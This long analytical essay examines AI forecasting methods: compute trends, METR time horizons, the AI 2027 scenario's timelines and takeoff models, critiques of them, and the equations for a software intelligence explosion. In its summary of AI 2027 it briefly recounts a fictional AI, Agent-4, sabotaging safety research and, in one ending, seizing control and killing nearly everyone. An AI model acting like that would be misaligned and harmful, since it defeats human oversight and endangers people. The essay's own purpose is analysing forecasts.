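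Aschenbrenner started his count with OpenAI's language models. GPT-4, released in 2023, used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 from 2019, and better algorithms added a further 10- to 100-fold gain. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Over the longer term, compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown about threefold a year. He therefore expected effective compute, which combines the two, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, and to bring another jump as large as that from preschooler to high-school student.

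Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 100,000-fold increase is a little generous. Two trends that each add half an order of magnitude a year produce a 10,000-fold increase in four years. Reaching 100,000 requires either a fifth year or the $100 billion computing cluster, which he considered plausible but less certain than a smaller one. His ranges for compute and algorithms together allow anything from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase, and his written argument would be much the same at either end.

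The school ages serve as thresholds, much as the names of Kahn and Wiener's income bands did. The label "high-school student" leads readers to expect university and a doctorate next. Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison was flawed. He also relied on a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, memory and time to reason so that a chatbot can become something like a remote colleague. The graph of effective compute leaves out unhobbling, although the most important event in the story, AI starting to do a researcher's job, partly depends on it.

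Aschenbrenner's forecast of inputs has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 12 to 60 times the compute Aschenbrenner estimated for GPT-4, an increase over a little more than two years in which his trend predicts about 15 times. If efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute grew by almost 1.2 orders of magnitude a year and would pass the 100,000-fold mark during 2027.

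Algorithmic efficiency is harder to check because leading companies no longer publish what they know about it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates of its growth differ by an order of magnitude between sources. Algorithmic efficiency contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast, and six years after that forecast it is still the least certain of the measured inputs.

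Growth in training compute may also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than that if they last longer or use a bigger share of the chips. They have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit they will reach around 2027 on current trends. A company's share of the world's chips is also limited. Once runs reach both limits, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. Davidson's model included such a slowdown, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

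### Does enough compute produce the ability?

All of these forecasts assume that a certain amount of effective compute gives AI a certain ability. Experiments on scaling laws provide good evidence for part of this, showing that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. But researchers have found no comparable law for how small the error must be before a model can replace an engineer.

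Davidson had to rely heavily on judgement to estimate how much more training compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggested a gap of only one or two. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far, an extrapolation Davidson called heroic. He settled on four orders of magnitude, regarded anything from one to eight as plausible, and ranked the gap as the second most important parameter for the length of takeoff.

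Tadepalli objects to combining everything into one quantity. If only total research effort counts, enough copies of a weak AI can match a strong one. By the same logic, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, or how much work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed for an existing ability tenfold also raises effective compute tenfold, but it may add no new abilities. Epoch AI lists the single measure of algorithmic progress among GATE's limitations, along with the omission of training data.

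Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach. He argued that the brain was a poor guide and that advanced AI would probably come from a new method that nobody could express as a gain in efficiency. Progress since 2020 has mostly contradicted the second argument, because larger training runs and better algorithms kept producing more capable systems without a new paradigm. His expectation that advanced AI would arrive well before 2050 has held up better.

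The modellers mostly defend the assumption by pointing to this record. Epoch AI argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software, and Sarma and colleagues agree that compute trends help predict progress, because they follow from hardware costs and large investments. The record is good evidence that more effective compute will bring more capable AI, but much weaker evidence for where a particular threshold lies, because we would see steady improvement whether the threshold was 10³⁰ FLOP or 10³⁹. The updated version of Davidson's model agrees with current opinion about 2030, but this doesn't help locate the threshold either, because both are forecasts.

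Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, offered a more modest defence in a Cold Takes post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for ruling out extreme views. It did give people in 2020 a reason to take seriously the possibility of advanced AI within their lifetimes. But the early end of the range was less reliable, and planners who were reassured by the small chance of advanced AI by 2030 were relying on the wrong bound.

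In response to the objection, researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that forecasters no longer need to base the threshold on the brain, because they can now measure what AI systems do. Their models extrapolate the time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate when it will be long enough to automate a company's programming. This replaces a guess about biology with a measured trend, but forecasters still have to decide what time horizon would be sufficient.

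## How did AI 2027 arrive at its date, and how much depended on the assumed curve?

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, with a forecast based on time horizons. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI to speed up its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, led the project with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Five supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. A panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls.

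In the story, AI makes software research 50% faster by early 2026. A year later it has nearly automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model to catch up. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and within about a year builds superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. When signs appear that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and the AI gains control of everything and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and, partly by luck, keep control of the AI.

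### A year chosen before the model

In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained how the group chose the year. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could outperform people generally. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those. He also knew of no benchmark that he expected to stay hard for AI after 2027.

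By the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, which is consistent with a later median because the probability of a later date is spread over several decades.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released its study of time horizons only weeks before AI 2027 came out, so the timelines forecast that used it was a late addition. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The modelling didn't produce the date in the story, though it helped move his own median from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

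### Computing power came first

Romeo Dean did much of the work on the compute figures early, and the team copied the results into the scenario. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, measured the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65 times, limited mainly by the supply of advanced packaging and fast memory. Together, these would multiply the total by about 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

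He also expected the leading company's share of this total to rise from about 5% to 20%. The company's computing power would therefore grow about 40-fold in three years, from roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents to 20 million.

Some of these figures underlie particular events in the story. China has about 12% of the world's computing power throughout the forecast, so even a single national project would have less than OpenBrain. That makes stealing a finished model more attractive than training a better one. By the end of 2027, the leading company can use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, which makes human researchers irrelevant.

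The million copies are weak evidence for the scenario, though, because a company can run that many only after large gains in algorithmic efficiency, which the scenario assumes. Dean described the forecasts of production and distribution as relatively independent of AI 2027, but said the later sections, on how the company uses its chips, depended far more on the scenario's rapid progress.

The independent part has been fairly accurate so far. Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, counted more than 15 million. Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

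Yet a scenario's plot can depend only loosely on its figures, even when they are accurate. Lifland said the team could adjust the compute numbers after writing the scenario without changing very much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario with a different plot about Europe's position in AI, also draws heavily on AI 2027's projections.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. The AI system then attempts the same tasks. It succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

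The best public model in the data behind AI 2027, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that ratio, the model would complete 98% of one-minute tasks, half of 75-minute tasks and about one in six eight-hour tasks.

Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024. The faster trend is based on only a few models.

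The human times METR uses to measure task length are unreliable. METR's testers were competent but not top experts, and they didn't know the code they were working on. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) noted in *Timelines Forecast* that such testers took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than people who knew the code. Slow testers make the tasks look longer, which inflates the AI's horizon. METR also fits one curve to tasks of every length, so an AI that improves on only some of them can end up with a shorter measured horizon. Kokotajlo pointed this out in a post for the AI Futures Project, but guessed that such flaws made little difference in practice.

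### From fifteen minutes to ten years

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. They defined this as the point when a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

They then chose the time horizon that such an AI would need. Lifland thought it would have to complete real work that takes a person six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, because they are tidier than a company's real projects and METR's testers are slower than its engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was only a month and a half. (These are working times, with 2,000 hours to a year.)

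Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between the long-term trend and the recent one. They considered an exponential curve and a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each curve a probability of 45% and left the remaining 10% for growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave the exponential curve 50% and the superexponential one 40%.

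The next step was to estimate how much AI would speed up AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI already made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once it was a superhuman coder. Algorithms accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, which AI did not speed up. Making algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast therefore made overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

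Finally, they added time to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted a little because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. The table shows Lifland's median values for these steps and leaves out smaller adjustments, such as one for a slowdown in investment.

| Step | Superexponential curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 16.3 doublings | 37 months | 73 months |
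| With 4 months added for cost and speed | 41 months | 77 months |
| With the research speed-up | 21 months | 40 months |
| With 1.2 months subtracted for unreleased models | 20 months | 39 months |

The simplified sums, counted from April 2025, give dates of December 2026 and July 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, the full model with median parameters gives January 2027 and September 2028.

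With every other parameter at its median, the choice of curve therefore moves the date by 20 months. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, two months after the superexponential date and a year and a half before the exponential one, so only the superexponential curve gives a date early enough for the story.

Lifland and Jurkovic also ran a Monte Carlo simulation that randomly varied the type of curve as well as the parameters. Both got a median of 2027, although their required horizons differed by a factor of about 80. Lifland's 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039, but a scenario written as a story can use only one date.

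### Counting the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks also made by METR. People had up to eight hours to improve their score on each task. The best AI scored about 0.6, and the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would score about 1.5, and they expected AI to reach this in 2026 if its scores followed an S-shaped curve.

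An AI that excels at RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job. The benchmark's tasks are short, need little knowledge of a large codebase and provide a score that the AI can check as it works. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

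| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The curve matters less here, because the time horizon has to grow only until AI can do tasks that take people about a month, and the other gaps are estimated separately. But those estimates have even less data behind them. For work without feedback, Lifland guessed that not having a score to improve against would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real projects are even harder to evaluate, then took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier steps would have covered the rest. He asked OpenAI's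 o3-mini to combine the ranges and used its answer of 0.8 to 45 months.

FutureSearch's forecasters expected closing this gap to take three times as long as Lifland did. They pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts. An AI that depends on constant feedback could struggle with a vague assignment.

The method gave Lifland a median of 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032. All three also considered factors outside the model for their final forecasts, which had medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033.

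In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch attributes the extra year in its forecast mainly to possible government intervention or conflict, setbacks at the leading labs, and labs having other priorities. When other experienced forecasters chose the numbers, the same model gave a date five years later than the story's.

One objection to the method in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that forecasters have a poor sense of which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A defender replied that earlier benchmarks were much more obviously remote from real work, but conceded that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The objection applies most directly to the last row of the table, where each forecaster had to guess the size of gaps nobody had thought of.

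### A curve that ignores its starting point

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. One of the main objections follows from adding up the shrinking doubling times. With the forecast's median values, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. That formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the required horizon.

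The table shows how changing one of Lifland's median values affects the forecast number of months until AI reaches the required horizon, before any research speed-up.

| Changed value | Superexponential curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 73 |
| Horizon starts at 15 milliseconds | 43 | 145 |
| Horizon starts at 4 hours | 33 | 55 |
| Required horizon is one month | 28 | 42 |
| Required horizon is 1,200 years | 41 | 104 |
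| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 20 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 | 147 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 51 | – |
| Each doubling takes 15% less time | 28 | – |

Four hours is about a million times as long as 15 milliseconds. That difference moves the date by more than seven years on the exponential curve, but by less than one year on the superexponential curve, because the extra doublings at the end are very short.

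According to titotal, a Reddit user had already tried an even more extreme case, starting the full simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, while the median moved to 2035. The superexponential runs kept the most likely date in place, and the other runs moved the median. An AI with that horizon couldn't do any task, so a forecast that still peaks a year later depends little on what AI can currently do.

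The superexponential curve depends most on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each later doubling time shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling time a range but fixed the percentage at 10% in every run. They also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, though leaving out that uncertainty hardly matters on this curve.

In a May 2025 revision, Lifland added a range for the percentage, which delayed the median date by only a month. The parameter still matters, because a range around 10% adds both faster and slower curves, which largely cancel out at the median but widen the spread of dates.

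### Were there good reasons for the curve?

The supplement gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, models improved more slowly than their release dates suggest. The authors later agreed that their argument was mistaken.

Another reason for the assumed curve was the faster growth since 2024, though this could equally be a new exponential trend or a one-time gain from training AI to carry out longer tasks. AI 2027 also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal replied that AI learns from examples and that there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, but nobody had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

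METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve either. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit them, without endorsing any. The table shows when each curve reaches the time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | Jurkovic's horizon | Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
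| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

These curves don't all deserve the same weight, because some fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore the older models. The two fastest were probably too fast. In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, the host gave METR's latest 50% horizon as 14 hours, far short of the 80% horizon of a month and a half that Jurkovic required.

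### Differences between the code and the write-up

The write-up called one of the curves exponential, but that curve also became superexponential once the model added the research speed-up. The superexponential case therefore accelerated both because of its assumed curve and because of the research speed-up.

When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it gave a value of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, this means AI slowed research that year. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, so the formula contradicted the forecasters' own view of the recent past.

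The RE-Bench curve had no direct role in the simulation. The forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would reach a score of 1.5, and these differed from the fitted curve. The write-up listed those dates, and titotal withdrew a claim that it had left them out, but a reader could easily assume that they came from the fit. The fit also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5.

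The best-known graph of the time horizon trend didn't come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time instead of the model's 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. But Kokotajlo and Alexander had shown new AI results on it as early, weak support for their prediction.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

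The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted several of the criticisms but rejected the verdict that the model was bad.

The most important error was in the research speed-up. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the full speed-up, from 1.1 to 8.5. The code therefore gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this moved the median by nine months. In the simplified sums above, the correction adds about five months on the superexponential curve and ten on the exponential one.

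Johnson's suggestions had already led to the revision of May 2025, which moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added 13 months, accounted for diminishing returns. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, researchers make the easier discoveries first, so the same speed-up produces less and less progress.

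Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project called this a substantial change but a normal one in a young field, and stressed that 30% is still a serious possibility. That is a fair defence of writing about 2027. But the 27-month shift is larger than the 20-month gap between the two curves, so the original date depended at least as much on how the model handled research speed-up as on the curve.

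The authors kept the superexponential curve and wrote that they should have given it more than 45%. The original supplement had mentioned their main argument only with reservations. If AI eventually does every task better than people, it will succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

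The authors measure an AI's time horizon by how long its tasks take people, and allow the AI more time and computing power for longer tasks. An AI with an infinite horizon therefore has to solve only the problems that people can solve, not every conceivable problem. They also argue that planning and correcting mistakes help with every part of a long project, so an AI that has mastered thousand-year tasks needs few new skills for two-thousand-year ones.

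The argument is good, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers would imply for the curve. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before for tasks between hours and weeks, and 30% less for tasks between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve sped up too much at short horizons, relative to long ones. But AI had to pass through the short horizons first, and a date in early 2027 left little time for that.

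The AI 2027 team also responded to the problem of the starting point, saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time, because on this curve a weaker AI improves more slowly. For a start at 15 milliseconds, the first doubling would then take about two years, and AI would need about 16 years to reach 15 minutes, so the date would depend heavily on the starting horizon after all. This adjustment makes the curve coherent, but the published code didn't include it. Even with the adjustment, the forecast depends on the current doubling time, which was between 3.5 and 7 months in METR's data.

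The AI Futures Project mostly conceded the remaining points. It agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, blamed a lack of time, and dropped the step from its next model. It denied misrepresenting the code but clarified the write-up. It also found another error in the graph, which made the curve rise too fast in 2025. A typical run of the model predicted shorter horizons for that year than the graph showed, so the project noted that new AI results would have favored short timelines even more when compared with such a run. With the speed-up corrected, the superexponential curve also fitted the older data much better, though the project admitted that this was partly luck because it had never tested the fit.

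### Is a flawed model better than none?

The deeper disagreement was about what such a model is for. In titotal's view, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Some people were already basing life decisions on AI 2027, and titotal thought people would do better to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school is guessing how soon AI will do lawyers' work, whether or not they put a number on it. The project considered "vibes+modeling", or intuition combined with a model, better than intuition alone. It compared its work to war games about Taiwan, which prepare officers for a conflict without predicting its course. It also said that publishing a flawed model lets other people improve it.

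The last point has the best evidence behind it. Johnson and titotal could find the errors, including the nine-month bug, because the authors had published the model's code and a description of it. They could not have checked Kokotajlo's intuition in the same way. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model's first result trustworthy. The model also still relied on intuition where it mattered most. Lifland told AXRP that the team had crudely picked a value that seemed roughly reasonable for how much shorter each doubling would be than the last. He thought this reliance on intuition was unavoidable until forecasters could agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would be enough.

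Others doubted that any smooth curve was right. A reader who works on AI safety commented below the authors' reply that AI might need at least one more breakthrough before it could manage long projects reliably. When a breakthrough will come is very hard to predict, so allowing for one would make the range of dates much wider and the early dates less likely.

The scenario's pace has proved more accurate than the model's details. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication instead of 23, between mid-2027 and the beginning of 2028. However, this comparison covers the years before the two curves diverge most, so it is weak evidence about which curve is right.

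The choice of curve still matters in the model that replaced this one in December 2025. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching to an exponential curve delays the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, by five years to 2034. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they had recently, even the exponential curve gives 2030. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to create and to test on people. Forecasters then couldn't tell from METR's data whether growth was still exponential or had become faster than exponential.

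## What sets the speed of events once AI does AI research?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by December, and most of the story takes place in those nine months. If the same progress took nine years, the United States would hold two presidential elections in that time, and nobody would have to decide within weeks whether to trust the AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and its speed therefore matters to the plot at least as much as its start date.

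The case for a short takeoff depends on a feedback loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Modellers now concentrate on software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once but has to wait for a better chip to be manufactured. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more computing hardware, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

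### More researchers, harder ideas

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in technology. Applied to AI software, it is

yearly improvement = constant × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^(1 − β)

The software level is the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power. The exponent λ is at most 1. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

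With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this equation slows down. Once AI does the research, however, better software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers:

research effort = computing power × software level

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, combines the two equations. If computing power is fixed, the result is

percentage growth = constant × (software level)^(λ − β)

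The ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that all research so far adds up to 100 units. If r is 1.2, the total must reach 178 units for software to double, and 317 for it to double again. The first doubling takes 78 units of research and the second takes 139, which is 1.78 times as much. Twice as many AI researchers work on the second doubling, so they finish it in 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 19% longer even with twice as many researchers.

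The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes six.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Tenth | 28.5 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Total for ten doublings | 148 | 60 | 38 |
| Total for twenty doublings | 983 | 120 | 50 |

Twenty doublings take 82 years in the first column and about four years in the last. When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. AI 2027's superexponential curve for time horizons similarly fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

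But r doesn't determine how fast the loop runs at the start. Suppose that software doubles once a year when people do the research, and that automation initially makes this ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes just over a month. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take ten years at the human pace. With automation, they take about eight months if r is 1.2 and two and a half years if r is 0.8. Even a loop that slows down can produce a decade of progress within one presidential term, so a scenario writer needs to estimate the initial speed-up as well as r.

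### How AI 2027 filled nine months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement on this period, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) chose four milestones instead of starting from r. They estimated how long people would take to get from each to the next without AI's help or more hardware, and then how much AI would speed up research at each milestone.

The first milestone is the superhuman coder. Next is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 of them for each human researcher it has. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher, counted in doublings, is twice the gap between the company's best researcher and its median one. Artificial superintelligence has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task.

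| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

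(The four years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.)

The speed-up rises smoothly across each gap. Between the second and third milestones it goes from 25 to 250 and averages 64, so 19 years of human research take less than four months. People alone would need more than a century to cross all three gaps. Crossing them takes 13 months in the median forecast and nine in the story. The dates differ because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's events.

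The estimate that a superhuman coder would make AI research five times as fast is a product of smaller guesses. Coding would go about 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most promising project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They subtracted a little because identical copies of an AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

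The human times for the last two gaps depend heavily on a single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that by the time AI matched a median researcher at the company, people would have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. They guessed that people would need another five years to bring AI up to the level of the best researcher, which would raise total research by half, to 15 years. The superintelligent researcher is by definition twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research must rise by half twice more, to about 34 years, or 19 more.

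If the guess were ten years instead of five, total research would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80. People would need 60 years instead of 19 to close the gap, and with the same speed-ups it would take 11 months instead of four. The final gap would also grow to about 11 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% range for this guess ran from one year to 25, which is a large part of why their range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

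Their simulation varied these human times but kept the speed-ups fixed, although they thought the speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher could be anywhere from 8 to 139. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that this forecast, like the one for the superhuman coder, relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The months that depend on the speed-up

In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress three times as fast in January 2027, four times in March, ten times in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. By June most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully. The signs of sabotage by the newest system, Agent-4, appear in September, and the committee of officials and executives meets in October to consider whether to stop using it.

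The main argument against stopping is that the Chinese project is only two months behind. At 50 times the normal pace, two months contain more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic research. At early 2026's pace of 1.5 times normal, they would contain three months of it. A pause to investigate Agent-4 looks like surrender only because the speed-up is so large, so this scene does depend on the number. The whistleblower's leak of the evidence to the *New York Times* would be equally plausible at any speed-up.

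According to a note in the scenario, progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If it were five times slower from March 2027, the committee would meet in early 2030, after the 2028 presidential election. FutureSearch's forecasters again expected slower progress. They forecast about six and a half months between the first two milestones and a year between the next two, while Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast three to four months for each gap.

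The highest speed-ups have much less effect on events. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* puts the speed-up at the end of the story at 2,500, or nearly seven years of research a day. The scenario's own figures rise to a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into that estimate because they thought the story would be basically the same if the speed-up levelled off at 1,000.

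### Estimates of r

Their assumptions do imply an r of about 4. Under them, going from a median to a top researcher takes 50% more total research, or about 0.6 doublings, and makes AI research roughly five times as productive, or 2.3 doublings. The ratio of 2.3 to 0.6 gives r. In the equation above, with λ at 1, each doubling would then take about 40% less time than the one before.

Other modellers estimate r from history. They measure how fast efficiency has improved in some area of computing and divide by how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated a range of 1 to 4 this way. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli also lists estimates of 0.83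 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models.

Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, covers very different futures. Suppose again that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 0.4, the second doubling takes 17 months, the third four years and the fourth eleven, so the explosion ends almost immediately. If r is 3.6, infinitely many doublings fit into 15 months.

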